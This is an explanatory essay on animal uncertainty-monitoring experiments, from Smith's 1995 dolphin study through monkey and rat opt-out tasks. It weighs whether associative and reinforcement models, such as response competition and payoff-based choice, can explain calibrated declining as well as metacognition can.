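# Animal uncertainty-monitoring experiments and associative explanations of calibrated behavior

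## What did the dolphin and the monkeys do, and what was claimed for it?

Comparative psychologists who study uncertainty monitoring test whether animals can tell when they are likely to be wrong. They usually use an opt-out task, a discrimination or memory test in which the animal may decline a trial instead of answering it. Since 1995 they have given such tasks to a dolphin, macaques, capuchin monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons. Some of these animals decline mostly when they are at risk of an error. Nearly all researchers accept that the animals behave this way, but they disagree about the cause.

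The method grew out of research on metacognition in people. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) defines metacognition as monitoring and controlling one's own cognition. Psychologists study it in people mostly by asking them questions, such as how well they have learned a list or how sure they are of an answer. Because animals cannot answer such questions, Smith and his colleagues reduced the human judgment to a form that needs no words, as *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes. Students who know their limits skip some essay questions in an exam and answer others, and an experimenter can give an animal the option to skip too.

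### A dolphin and a tone of 2,100 Hz

J. David Smith and five colleagues published the first of these experiments in 1995, with a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua as the subject. On each trial, Natua heard a repeating tone and touched a response paddle. On half the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz, and the correct response was High. On the other half it was lower, anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, and the correct response was Low. High and Low were the primary responses, meaning answers to the task itself. Correct responses earned food, and errors brought a timeout during which he could earn nothing. Psychologists call such consequences reinforcement when they change how often an animal makes a response. A subject's reinforcement history is the record of rewards and penalties that followed its responses to given stimuli.

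Natua could also make a third response, which brought no food itself but replaced the current trial with one the experimenters had chosen to be easy. Researchers now call declining a trial in this way the uncertainty response, whether or not the animal feels uncertain.

The experimenters varied the Low tones to find Natua's threshold, the pitch at which he could no longer reliably tell Low from High. Smith and colleagues put it at about 2,080 Hz, less than one percent below the 2,100 Hz High tone. His uncertainty responses peaked close to this threshold, near 2,085 Hz in the 2019 account, while Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, put the peak 14 Hz below the High tone. He mostly answered Low well below that point and High at 2,100 Hz. He declined most in the narrow band where the two response curves cross and his accuracy was at chance. The 1995 study also tested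 human listeners, who declined sparingly and mostly near their own thresholds, much as the dolphin did.

Natua declined most often on tones he was about equally likely to get right or wrong, not on those he was most likely to get wrong. Low tones even closer to 2,100 Hz mostly drew the High response, so when he answered them he was usually wrong. The likely reason is that a tone of, say, 2,097 Hz sounded to him just like a High tone, and since half of all trials were true High tones, answering High to anything that sounded like one was a good policy. Whatever drove the uncertainty response, it depended on how the tone sounded to the dolphin, not on the frequency the experimenters had set.

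Natua also swam differently on different trials. On those he could solve, he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On others he swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tone rated these behaviors. A factor analysis of the ratings, which looks for a few common dimensions behind many correlated measurements, found one strong factor made up of hesitancy, slowing and wavering. Scores on this factor varied with pitch along the same curve as the uncertainty responses.

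Keeping the raters blind was important because someone who knew that a tone was hard could easily see doubt in the swimming, but blinding does not settle how to interpret the wavering. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, a later paper on the same kind of behavior in apes, treats it as an awkward case for theories of metacognition. A wavering animal can feel its own movement, which is a private cue, but observers can also see it. The paper adds that in people such behaviors contribute to reports of confidence and difficulty. Natua may therefore have declined partly because he had begun to waver, or the wavering and the declining may have had a common cause, and the two matching curves are consistent with both explanations.

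### Pixels instead of tones

The dolphin study had a small sample of one animal. In 1997, Smith, Shields and colleagues adapted the design to a visual task for people and rhesus monkeys in *The uncertain response in humans and animals*. In this sparse-dense task, the subject judges whether a field of lit pixels on a screen is sparse or dense. Some fields are clearly one or the other, while others are close to the breakpoint between the two classes. As before, the subject can use a third response to escape to an easier trial. The human subjects escaped selectively from the difficult trials.

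Monkeys show the same pattern on similar tasks. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* reviews the animal results before turning to children, and cites discriminations of brightness, line length and circle size. Monkeys do worst near the breakpoint, and they can use the uncertainty response on just those trials. The paper also lists uncertainty responses in tests of hearing, timing, memory and quantity, so the pattern does not depend on one kind of stimulus. It notes that researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results.

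The tone and pixel-density tasks share a weakness. For example, if answers to fields of medium density often lead to bad outcomes, a monkey could learn to decline whenever it sees such a field, without monitoring its own state. Smith's group saw this problem early. In 1997 Wendy Shields, Smith and David Washburn published a same-different task in which no single density could be the cue.

On each trial, a rhesus monkey saw two rectangles filled with randomly placed lit pixels. The correct answer was Same if their densities matched and Different if not. A computer adjusted the size of the difference to the animal's recent performance to keep the task hard. The experimenters also varied the overall density, so a Same pair could be sparse or dense, and a monkey had to respond to the relation between the rectangles to do well. Two monkeys still declined trials most often near the boundary between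 Same and Different, where the difference was too small to judge. Six people did the same task, and the monkey and human performance profiles correlated at 0.98.

That number has become one of the best known in this literature, but part of the agreement between the profiles comes from the task. Any subject that can do the task at all will answer Different to large differences and will answer Same more often as the difference shrinks. It is still striking that monkeys and people placed their uncertainty responses in the same region and in similar proportion. Two systems can produce the same curve in different ways, though, and a high correlation between the curves cannot rule that out.

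Smith and colleagues argued in 2009 that low-level stimulus cues could not have triggered the monkeys' uncertainty responses, because the cue that mattered was an abstract relation. They acknowledged the objection that a relation can also be a controlling stimulus, if one is willing to call anything a stimulus, but replied that defining the word so broadly leaves it explaining nothing. They argued that no one would call it stimulus control if an animal reported doubt about whether a proof of God's existence was circular.

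This is a fair point about how sophisticated the judgment was, but it is less persuasive about the uncertainty response. A monkey could need real conceptual skill to compare two densities and still have learned from penalties alone to decline pairs that barely differ. The same-different task addressed the explanation based on simple visual cues, but not the one based on reinforcement.

### When does declining pay?

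Whether it is sensible to decline a trial depends on what is at stake as well as on how hard the trial is. Let p be the probability that the subject's best answer is right, g the gain from a correct answer, l the loss from an error, and o the payoff for declining, all in the same units. An answer brings g with probability p and costs l with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

p × g − (1 − p) × l.

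Declining is worth o for certain. Answering is the better choice when p × g − (1 − p) × l > o. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (g + l) > o + l, and so the rule is to answer only if

p > (o + l) / (g + l).

If a correct answer gains 1, an error loses 1 and declining brings 0, a subject should answer when its chance of being right is above (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In a task with two possible answers, the better one always has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, so the subject never gains by declining, even on the hardest trials. If an error loses 3 instead, the threshold rises to (0 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75. A subject with a 95 percent chance of being right can then expect 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 from answering, so it should answer. At 50 percent it can expect 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so it should decline. An opt-out task therefore needs either a large enough penalty for errors or some advantage to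 declining.

Natua got a timeout for each error, and declining led to a trial that he would almost certainly get right. If that easy trial was worth 0.4 more to him than an ordinary next trial (an invented figure), and the gain from a correct answer (g) and the loss from an error (l) were both 1, his bar for answering would have been a 1.4/2 = 0.7 chance of being right. Once the value of declining (o) is as large as g, the bar reaches 1 and the best policy is to decline every trial.

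Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions under noisy evidence, connects the rule's probabilities to the tones Natua heard. Each stimulus leaves an impression on an internal scale, and the same stimulus can leave different impressions because perception and memory are noisy. The subject divides the scale with two criterion lines. In Natua's task, he would answer Low for impressions below the lower line, answer High for those above the upper line, and decline for those in between. Smith models monkeys' memory judgments in this way. With a gain of 1, a loss of 3 and nothing for declining, the lines belong at the points where the probability that the tone is High equals 0.25 and 0.75.

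This model does not specify how an animal comes to place its lines well. The animal might estimate its chance of being right on each trial and compare that with the stakes, or trial and error might move the lines back and forth over hundreds of trials until the animal incurred fewer penalties. If both processes end with the lines in the same place, they produce the same response curves.

Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, put a related objection in terms of human memory research. A witness in court has to decide what to report and what to hold back. In their experiments, people who were free to withhold answers were more accurate in what they did report, and they withheld more when the incentive for accuracy was stronger. Goldsmith and Koriat split this performance into monitoring, or assessing how likely an answer is to be right, and control, or deciding whether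 to report it. In the payoff rule, p comes from monitoring and the threshold for reporting comes from control. Their account also includes how much the subject remembers and whether the decision to report follows the monitoring. Experimenters can measure each of these in people by requiring an answer to every item, asking for a confidence rating, and then separately letting the person choose what to report.

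The animal experiments had only the decision to decline as a measure of confidence. An animal that declines often may be a poor judge of its own accuracy, or it may judge well and be cautious. Goldsmith and Koriat concluded that it is not enough for animals to behave as if they monitor their knowledge; experimenters have to separate monitoring from control. They had some hope that Natua's wavering would make this possible. If hesitation could serve as a separate measure of confidence, experimenters could raise the incentive for accuracy and see whether the animal declined more without hesitating more.

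### The claims, and Morgan's Canon

The 1995 paper cautiously described the human and dolphin responses as cognitive analogs that might depend on controlled decision processes. *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, in print 2003, online 2004) openly discussed metacognition. In an accompanying commentary, Goldsmith and Koriat took the article's thesis to be that monkeys and dolphins have at least a rudimentary ability to monitor what they know and to act on the result.

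Claims of this kind are subject to Morgan's Canon, an old rule from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan that researchers should explain an animal's behavior by the lowest psychological process that could produce it. Anyone who attributes the behavior to metacognition therefore has to show that learned links between stimuli, responses and outcomes are not enough to explain it.

Associative learning might be enough to explain Natua's behavior, as Smith and colleagues themselves conceded in 2009. Tones near the threshold mostly brought him timeouts, and the uncertainty response brought him an easy trial. He could have learned to dislike and avoid those tones, which would account for the whole curve. This explanation is harder to dismiss because opt-out tasks require so much practice. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, list intensive training and the chance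 of learning from cues among the method's disadvantages.

Ten years later Smith and colleagues were far less conciliatory. They argued that an animal cannot associate a response with a threshold stimulus. A tone 15 Hz below the High tone, heard about a minute after the previous tone, is not recognizable as a separate pitch that could prompt a third response. Similarly, someone in the shower who half hears a phone does not know whether it is ringing; they do not perceive a special class of maybe-a-phone sounds. Smith and colleagues added that the tendencies to respond High and Low are equal at the threshold, so neither can determine the response, and that in many experiments the uncertainty response earns no reward that would strengthen the tendency to choose it. They concluded that some higher-level process must decide the response, and that Natua's wavering was perhaps a visible sign of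 it. They did not claim that the process was conscious.

The argument works best against a crude account in which the dolphin sorts tones into three classes. It is weaker against an account in which the dolphin's response tendencies vary smoothly with pitch, because then threshold tones don't need a class of their own. Both primary responses only need to be weaker near the threshold. The point about unrewarded uncertainty responses may hold for other experiments, but in Natua's the response led to an easy trial, which was likely to lead to food. An animal drawn equally to two paddles might well waver without any thought about its own mind.

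The behavior therefore tracks accuracy, at least as far as the animal's senses allow, but it is still an open question what inside the animal does the tracking. Smith's 2003 article credits comparative psychologists with insisting on asking which cue or signal the animal responds to, a question that researchers studying human metacognition have often neglected.

Part of the dispute is about what "metacognition" means. Subias and colleagues distinguish declarative metacognition, in which a subject attributes mental states such as knowledge and beliefs to itself, from procedural metacognition, in which feelings of knowing or uncertainty guide behavior without any concepts of mental states. Critics and defenders of the claims about Natua could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the procedural kind should be called metacognition. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that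 an animal could behave this way with beliefs about the world and none about its own mind.

### From calibration to credence

Calibration is agreement between confidence, stated or implied, and accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Opt-out behavior is only indirect evidence of calibration. A single decline shows at most that the subject's estimate of being right, if it has one, fell below its threshold for answering. Selective declining shows that something in the animal ranks ambiguous trials below clear ones. To show that its implied confidence also matches its accuracy, one would have to know the threshold, which depends on what a fish, a timeout and an easy trial are worth to a dolphin. The response curves do not supply those values, so people who call Natua's behavior calibrated use the word more loosely than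 a forecaster would.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, and it combines with goals to guide many different actions. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain takes an umbrella and turns down an even bet on sunshine. If the credence falls to 0.1, both choices change. Good calibration does not require credences. An almanac has no beliefs, but if it prints, for each date, the share of past years in which it rained, it will be well calibrated for as long as the climate stays the same.

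Training could calibrate a response in much the same way. Rewards and penalties reflect how often each answer was right. If they shape the animal's tendency to decline, that tendency will come to match its accuracy, even without a credence, or degree of belief, that could guide a different decision. The same problem arises with language models, which are programs trained to predict text. When their expressed confidence matches how often they are right, training may have produced the match directly. To infer credence from calibration, one needs evidence that a single state guides several kinds of decision and adjusts to new goals, including in situations where past rewards could not have taught the response.

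Natua's record contains a little of this. His hesitation was a second behavior that followed the same curve, and as far as anyone reports, the experimenters did not train it. But a dolphin does not waver in front of a paddle because it believes one thing and wants another. Natua's one real decision under uncertainty was whether to decline, and the food and timeouts he received could have taught him when to do that.

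## How could reinforcement history alone produce the same behavior?

In 2009, Smith and colleagues listed three ways food and timeouts could have taught Natua to decline. First, the timeouts could have made him averse to threshold tones. Second, he could have learned a gradient of reward. Each outcome came right after the response that earned it, so he could have learned how reliably High and Low were rewarded at each pitch and declined where neither was rewarded reliably. Third, the uncertainty response brought an easy trial and usually a fish, so it could have become attractive whatever tone was playing.

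All three mechanisms lead the animal to decline trials near the threshold, but under different conditions. Aversion works only if the animal can recognize the bad stimuli when they return. A gradient of reward works only if outcomes follow responses closely enough for the animal to connect them. Direct reward needs neither condition, because the animal is drawn to the uncertainty response itself. Making the stimuli unrecognizable therefore doesn't rule out direct reward, and no longer rewarding the uncertainty response doesn't rule out aversion or the gradient.

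Much of the argument over these explanations took place in a 2009 special issue of *Comparative Cognition and Behavior Reviews*. By then, Beran (2019) recalls, Smith's group had acknowledged that low-level associative mechanisms could explain the early results. The group had itself built one of the models that showed this.

### A flat line and two slopes

Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*, used formal models to test how much of the observed behavior simple learning could reproduce. Their best-known model is based on response strength, the learned tendency to make a given response to a given stimulus.

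Suppose stimuli lie on a single scale with the boundary between two classes at 0. High is the correct response to stimuli at +0.5 and +2, and Low is correct for those at −0.5 and −2. The stimuli at ±0.5 are hard to classify, those at ±2 are easy, and all four are equally common. The animal's senses add random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a stimulus at +0.5 may seem to be at 1.2 on one trial and at −0.3 on the next. The animal can base its response only on this noisy impression, called the percept.

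Training makes the High response strongest for percepts that resemble the easy High stimulus, and its strength falls off exponentially toward the middle of the scale. Let the strength be 1 at +2 and above, and e^(−d) at a distance d below +2. The strength of the Low response is the mirror image, with its peak at −2 and below. At a percept of 0.5, High has a strength of e^(−1.5), or 0.22, and Low has 0.08. At a percept of 0, both have 0.14.

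Past rewards have also given the uncertainty response some strength, say 0.22, which is the same at every point on the scale. On each trial the animal always makes the strongest response, a rule that Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, singles out as perhaps the most interesting part of the model. It therefore answers High when the percept is above 0.5, answers Low when it is below −0.5, and declines in between, where the uncertainty response is stronger than the other two.

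Suppose an animal has learned two primary responses and also has a weak general tendency to decline trials. It will decline whenever both primary responses are weaker than that tendency. Researchers can call this response competition. It doesn't require the animal to have learned anything about hard stimuli or to assess its own state.

The flat line also avoids Smith's argument that an animal cannot attach a response to a threshold stimulus it does not recognize, because here the animal attaches the uncertainty response to no particular stimulus. Crystal and Foote draw the same distinction in *Metacognition in animals*. Under their stimulus-response hypothesis, an animal learns to decline particular stimuli, while under their stimulus-independent hypothesis, it has a constant low tendency to decline anything. They argue that most experiments had tested only the first.

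### Choosing whatever has paid best

The height of the flat line is arbitrary in this example, since nothing in the model explains why declining should have a strength of 0.22 instead of 0.05. In *Metacognition in animals* (which shares its main title with Crystal and Foote's article), Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti offered a model in which the payoffs determine this height. They had developed this behavioral economic model to explain how reinforcement affects animals' judgments of time. It assumes that perception is noisy and that the animal makes whichever response has the highest learned payoff for its current percept.

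If a correct answer earns an amount A and an error earns nothing, the payoff for answering High at percept x is

payoff of High at x = P(High is correct, given x) × A.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that High is correct. For the example's percept of 0.5, the height of the bell curve of noise around each stimulus shows how readily that stimulus would have produced the percept. The heights for the two High stimuli are 0.399 and 0.130, which add up to 0.528 when summed before rounding. The heights for the two Low stimuli are 0.242 and 0.018, which add up to 0.260. The probability that High is correct is therefore 0.528/(0.528 + 0.260) = 0.67, so answering High is worth 0.67 of a reward.

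If the animal kept a running average of the rewards it received for choosing High whenever a stimulus seemed to be at 0.5, the average would settle at 0.67 without the animal knowing Bayes' theorem. This is the simplest form of the gradient of reward.

Now suppose that declining always yields 0.67 of a reward. Answering yields more than that on average when the percept is farther than about 0.5 from the boundary, and less when it is closer. The animal therefore declines when the percept is between −0.5 and 0.5, the same range as in the flat-line model, and the noise determines how often each stimulus produces a percept in that range.

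| Trials | Declined | Accuracy when forced to answer | Accuracy when it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (±0.5) | 34% | 69% | 76% |
| Easy (±2) | 6% | 98% | 99% |

The animal declines hard trials far more often than easy ones, and it does better on trials it chooses to take than on trials it must answer. Suppose it faces 100 hard trials. If it had to answer them all, it would get about 69 right and 31 wrong. When it can decline, it declines the 34 on which the percept falls near the boundary. It would have got about 19 of these right and 15 wrong, little better than guessing. On the remaining 66 it gets about 50 right and 16 wrong, so its accuracy rises from 69 to 76 percent. On easy trials the percept seldom falls near the boundary, so there are few poor trials to decline.

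Both models begin with an animal that has finished its training, so they don't describe how it learns its strengths or payoffs. Le Pelley (2012) later built a model that updates them trial by trial. The two earlier models still produce the two results that researchers had treated as the signature of metacognition.

### What the chosen-forced comparison rules out

Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth proposed the standard behind those two results in a 1999 study of pigeons. As Crystal and Foote describe it, an animal must decline more often as the task gets harder, and it must be more accurate on tests it chose to take than on tests it could not decline, with the gap growing with difficulty. Researchers call the second requirement the chosen-forced comparison. Inman and Shettleworth also wanted the animal to choose whether to take the test before the test appeared.

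An animal might learn to decline tests when some external sign marks them as difficult. It would then decline the right kind of trial without knowing which particular trials it was going to fail, so its accuracy would be the same whether it chose the test or had to take it. An animal that knew when it did not know would decline just the trials it was likely to fail, so it would be less accurate when forced to take the test than when it chose to.

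The first half of this reasoning is sound. Suppose a light signaled whether each trial was hard or easy, and the invented animal declined a random 34 percent of the hard trials and 6 percent of the easy ones. Its accuracy would be 69 percent on hard trials and 98 percent on easy ones, whether the tests were chosen or forced. Comparing chosen with forced tests detects such an animal, as long as the experimenter makes the comparison separately at each level of difficulty. With all trials pooled, the same animal scores 86 percent on chosen tests and 83 percent on forced ones, because it has taken more of the easy trials.

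The second half fails because the animal's percept, as well as its knowledge that it does not know, varies with accuracy from trial to trial. When noise pushes a hard stimulus toward the boundary, it makes a wrong answer more likely and weakens both primary responses. The animal then declines a trial it would probably have failed, based only on its impression of the stimulus. Smith and colleagues concluded from their modeling that the comparison does not resolve the concern about aversion either.

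So an advantage on chosen trials is evidence that declining depends on something inside the animal that is related to whether it will be right. Finding no advantage would be good reason to doubt the stronger claims. But a first-order state, meaning a state about the world such as a weak impression that a tone was high, is enough to produce the advantage.

### Rats, pellets and risk

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal relied on the chosen-forced comparison when they reported metacognition in rats in 2007. A rat heard a burst of noise at one of eight durations between 2 and 8 seconds, and had to classify it as short or long. Before the levers for answering were available, it poked its nose into one opening to take the test or another to decline. On a third of the trials, only the opening for taking the test was lit. A correct answer earned six pellets and a wrong one earned none, while declining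 always earned three.

The rats declined the test more often when the duration was near the middle of the range. Accuracy fell as the durations became harder to classify, and according to Crystal (2019), it fell more steeply when the rats had to take the test. The study therefore met Inman and Shettleworth's standard, including the requirement that the choice come before the test. That requirement helps less here than it seems to, because the rat had already heard the noise when it chose an opening. Its impression of the duration could guide the choice, just as the percept could in the invented example.

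This study was a convenient test for the behavioral economic model because every response had a known payoff in pellets. The model failed at first because a rat that valued pellets strictly by their number would never have a reason to decline. Even at the exact boundary, where a rat has a 50 percent chance of being right, answering is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 pellets on average, the same as declining, and everywhere else answering is worth more.

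Jozefowiez and colleagues solved this with risk aversion. Many animals prefer a fixed amount of food to a variable amount with the same average, and the usual explanation is that each extra unit of food adds less value than the one before. In the model, A pellets are worth A^c, where c is below 1 for an animal that dislikes risk. The best fit for the rats was c = 0.46. Three pellets are then worth 1.66 and six are worth 2.28, so the smaller reward is worth 73 percent as much as the larger. A rat should therefore decline the test whenever its chance of being right is below 73 percent.

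Other experiments support risk aversion, so it is a fair assumption, but Jozefowiez and colleagues chose this value of c to match how often the rats declined. They had already chosen the amount of perceptual noise to match the rats' accuracy on forced tests. That left accuracy on chosen tests as the only real prediction, and the model got it partly wrong. It predicted higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced tests at every duration, but the rats showed this advantage only for the hardest. The rats also declined the easiest durations more often than the model predicted. Jozefowiez and colleagues considered the misfit irrelevant to their main point.

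Their main point was that a system with no metacognitive part can meet both criteria. That still holds despite the misfit, but the misfit is evidence against the further idea that rats work the way the model does. The rats may sometimes have declined for reasons unrelated to the noise they had heard, which would raise the rate of declining on easy trials without improving accuracy on the trials they didn't decline. Adding this assumption would be a small repair to the model.

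Crystal and Foote gave up their earlier argument. They agreed that the flat-line model applied to their rat data and concluded that the field needed new methods.

### If declining earns nothing

In 2006, a year before the rat study, Michael Beran and three colleagues published an experiment from Smith's group in which the uncertainty response brought no food, hint or easy trial. Two rhesus monkeys saw a group of dots on a screen and used a joystick to report whether there were more or fewer than a central number, which was never shown. A correct answer earned a pellet, and an error brought a 20-second timeout. To respond "uncertain", the monkeys moved the cursor down to a question mark, which ended the trial and started the next one, chosen at random.

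The central number varied between sessions, from 3 to 7. Four dots are hard to judge against 3 and much easier against 7, so no display was hard in every session. The monkeys made most of their errors, and used the question mark most, on numbers close to the current center. Smith and colleagues called this the purest uncertainty response possible and argued that the objection about direct reward no longer applied.

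Crystal and Foote still found two sources of reinforcement. Experimenters had reinforced both monkeys' uncertainty responses in an earlier study, and the monkeys' training had rewarded them with food for moving a joystick, including downward. This history could have left a weak tendency to move the joystick down, and the flat line requires only that. Retraining would move the slopes for More and Less, and so would also move the region where the flat line lies above both, which would account for the shifting center.

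They also noted that declining avoids timeouts and so leaves more time for earning food. To measure this effect, they simulated the monkeys' task with the pellets and timeouts from the 2006 study and varied the height of the flat line from 0 to 1. Food per minute peaked at an intermediate height. An animal could find the best height by trial and error, even though declining never earned a pellet.

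Smith and colleagues replied that declining gets an animal food sooner only if it already picks out the difficult trials, which requires some way to monitor difficulty. An animal that declined every trial would never eat, and one that declined easy trials would only postpone its next pellet. They argued that metacognition therefore produces the faster rewards, rather than the reverse.

We can test both claims with the invented animal. Suppose that every trial takes 3 seconds, a correct answer earns one pellet, an error adds 20 seconds, and declining earns nothing. The animal earns about 7.9 pellets a minute if it never declines, 7.1 if it declines a random fifth of trials, and 9.2 if it declines the same number but only when the percept is within 0.5 of the boundary.

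Smith and colleagues are right that declining trials benefits an animal only if it declines selectively. Their inference that the animal must be monitoring its uncertainty is weaker, because a tendency to decline that is equally strong for every stimulus would also produce selective declining. This tendency exceeds the tendencies to make the main-task responses only where those are weak, and they are weak in the middle of the stimulus range because of how the animal learned the main task. The food rate would need to teach the animal only how strong the tendency to decline should be.

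The timeouts are the more convincing of the two sources of reinforcement that Crystal and Foote proposed. A tendency left over from an earlier study should fade over many unrewarded trials unless something maintains it, and the timeouts could do so. Declining carried no penalty in Beran's task, but an error lost the animal 20 seconds, or roughly three pellets at about nine pellets a minute. By the payoff rule, an animal should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent.

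Removing the timeouts as well would not help, as Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) explained in *Reinforcement and Metacognition* with the example of a quiz show. A contestant who knows nothing about soccer has to say which of two teams won a championship. A correct answer wins $1,000, and a wrong answer or "don't know" brings the next question. The contestant is fully aware of not knowing but should still guess, because a wrong answer loses nothing and declining gains nothing. Under these payoffs, even a person with perfect metacognition should answer every time, however unsure, and so should a pigeon.

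Any animal that declines trials sensibly must benefit from declining. Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that rewards explain only why the animal chooses at all, and that the real question is which information it uses to choose. They compare this with research on counting, where animals also work for food, but researchers want to know whether they respond to number or to something that varies with number, such as the total area of the dots in a display.

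If a metacognitive animal also needs an incentive, both sides have weaker arguments. Smith's group gains less by removing rewards from the task, and Crystal and Foote cannot argue against metacognition merely by finding an overlooked reward. Beran's experiment is still useful, but it shows less than was hoped. It rules out the explanation that the monkeys declined because the task directly rewarded declining. However, they received immediate penalties for errors, so the experiment left open whether aversion or a gradient of reward guided their choices to decline.

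### Can a model's fit settle the question?

Some of Smith's colleagues treated the success of associative models as settling the case against animal metacognition. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, report that editors and reviewers had recommended rejecting articles because an associative model fitted the data. They also report that one distinguished researcher described seeing such a fit as a conversion experience against animal metacognition.

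Researchers fitted two models to data from a macaque named Murph, who had completed about 3,000 trials of the sparse-dense task. In the associative model, the tendencies to respond "sparse" and "dense" weakened toward the middle of the density scale, while the tendency to decline stayed constant. In the metacognitive model, Murph monitored his uncertainty, set two confidence criteria on the density scale, and declined trials that fell between them. Each model had two adjustable parameters. The associative model's predictions differed from the 180 observed proportions by an average of 0.019, and the metacognitive model's by 0.014.

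Next they fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions instead of to the monkey's data. The two models' predictions differed by an average of 0.0013, too little to see on a graph. They also simulated 17 metacognitive performers, ranging from one that never declined to one that declined across more than half the scale, and fitted the associative model to each. The best-fitting height for the flat line rose smoothly as the confidence criteria moved further apart.

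The invented animal declined between −0.5 and 0.5 because the flat line was highest there, or because declining had earned the most reward there. Every percentage in the table would be the same if the animal had instead felt unsure in that range and placed its criteria at the two ends. A person who could describe that doubt in words would also produce the same percentages. People often produce the same curves as Murph in these tasks, and they say that conscious uncertainty prompts them to decline.

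Smith and colleagues conclude that inferring associative learning from an associative model's good fit is affirming the consequent. Rain would explain why someone is carrying an umbrella, but so would strong sun. They would apply the same rule to a metacognitive model, and they do not claim metacognition from that model's slightly better fit to Murph's data. To their credit, they hold back even though Murph's results would have slightly favored metacognition by the standard of Jozefowiez and colleagues, who had written that only a metacognitive model that accounted for the data better than its rivals could prove animal metacognition.

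The criticism succeeds against the strongest version of the associative claim. Jozefowiez and colleagues had suggested that Occam's razor, the preference for explanations with fewer parts, almost compels the conclusion that animals lack metacognition. But the two models of Murph are equally simple, so Occam's razor favors neither. The similarity between monkeys and people doesn't settle the question either. Smith and colleagues think it extravagant to explain the same curve differently in two related species. Jozefowiez and colleagues accept the similarity but conclude that perhaps simple learning explains much of human metacognition as well.

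But Smith and colleagues go too far in wanting to exclude these models from the discussion altogether. A model's fit cannot identify the process that produced a curve, but it can show that the curve is weak evidence for any one process. The 2008 models showed the problem with the chosen-forced comparison in this way. Crystal and Foote therefore advise researchers to simulate the simple mechanisms before running a new experiment, because if a flat line and two slopes predict the hoped-for result, the experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations.

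Models are more useful when their predictions can fail. Smith and colleagues give an example from research on categories, the theory that animals store every example of a category separately. A new item at the center of the category can't be close to all the stored examples, so the theory predicts that animals will not always accept it as a member. A macaque accepted such items at the maximum rate, and the theory's predictions were off by about 10 percent for each type of item.

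The behavioral economic model does make some predictions that could prove wrong. With c at 0.46, a rat offered four pellets for declining should answer only if it has at least an 83 percent chance of being right. If the offer fell to one pellet, the rat should never decline, since one pellet would be worth only 44 percent as much as six. An experimenter could test both predictions. But a rat that relied on a feeling of confidence and valued pellets the same way would change its behavior by the same amounts. The test would therefore help show how rats value food, but not what they use to judge their chances.

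In ordinary training, difficulty, errors and penalties all rise together toward the middle of the scale, so every explanation predicts that the animal will decline trials there. To learn which factor guides the animal, experimenters have to change the task so that these factors no longer rise together. Subias and colleagues describe a consensus by 2024 that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the animals' behavior. The studies they cite moved the uncertainty response to new tasks, required judgments about memory, or withheld feedback until the end of a block.

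## Did withholding feedback rule out reinforcement?

In ordinary training, food or a timeout follows each response almost at once, so the animal can connect the outcome to what it has just seen and done. Smith's group tried to break this connection by deferring feedback. The animal completes a block of trials without feedback, then gets its food and timeouts at the end, out of order. If it still declines the hard trials, it probably did not learn to do so from the outcomes of those trials.

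The control relies on a common view of simple learning, in which a reward strengthens the brain connections that were active just before it and a penalty weakens them. On this view, the trace of that activity soon fades, so a late outcome has little effect on those connections. Smith and colleagues suggest that immediate feedback could change connections between visual cortex and motor cortex, perhaps with help from cells in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. They hold that deferred feedback blocks this normal route.

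If feedback were only delayed, an animal with a good memory could still match outcomes to trials by their order. The experimenters therefore delivered all the food for correct responses first, then all the timeouts for errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a block has four trials and the animal gets the last one wrong. If it had a 75 percent chance of being right on each of the other three, the chance that it got at least one right is 98 percent (1 − 0.25³), so food would almost always come straight after the wrong answer. An animal that linked outcomes to responses by timing alone would learn nothing useful, and might even learn the wrong thing.

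The animal still has a reason to decline trials, because each error leads to a timeout at the end of the block and declining avoids that risk.

### One monkey of two

Smith, Redford and colleagues reported the first experiment of this kind in 2006, in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty monitoring*. They gave the sparse-dense task to people and two monkeys. The people and one of the monkeys declined trials adaptively under deferred feedback.

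Smith and colleagues later described the successful monkey's performance in detail. The experimenters had divided the density scale into 26 bins. Sparse was the correct response for bins 1 to 13 and Dense for bins 14 to 26. The monkey's Sparse and Dense response curves crossed at bin 9 rather than at the true boundary between bins 13 and 14, so he tended to answer Dense, incorrectly, to fields in bins 10 to 13.

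He declined trials in bins 6 and 13 equally often, although when he did answer, he was right 95 percent of the time in bin 6 and only 24 percent in bin 13. His uncertainty responses centered on bin 9, his own boundary, and became rarer at about the same rate on either side of it. Across the whole scale, how often he declined a bin was essentially unrelated to how often he got it right.

This is strong evidence against two of the explanations based on reinforcement history. If timeouts had made him averse to the fields that led to them, he should have avoided bin 13 far more than bin 6. If he had learned how reliably each response was rewarded at each density, he should have discovered that Sparse was rewarded in bins 10 to 13 and moved his boundary toward its proper place. His boundary stayed at bin 9, which suggests that the control worked and he never got the information he needed to correct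 it.

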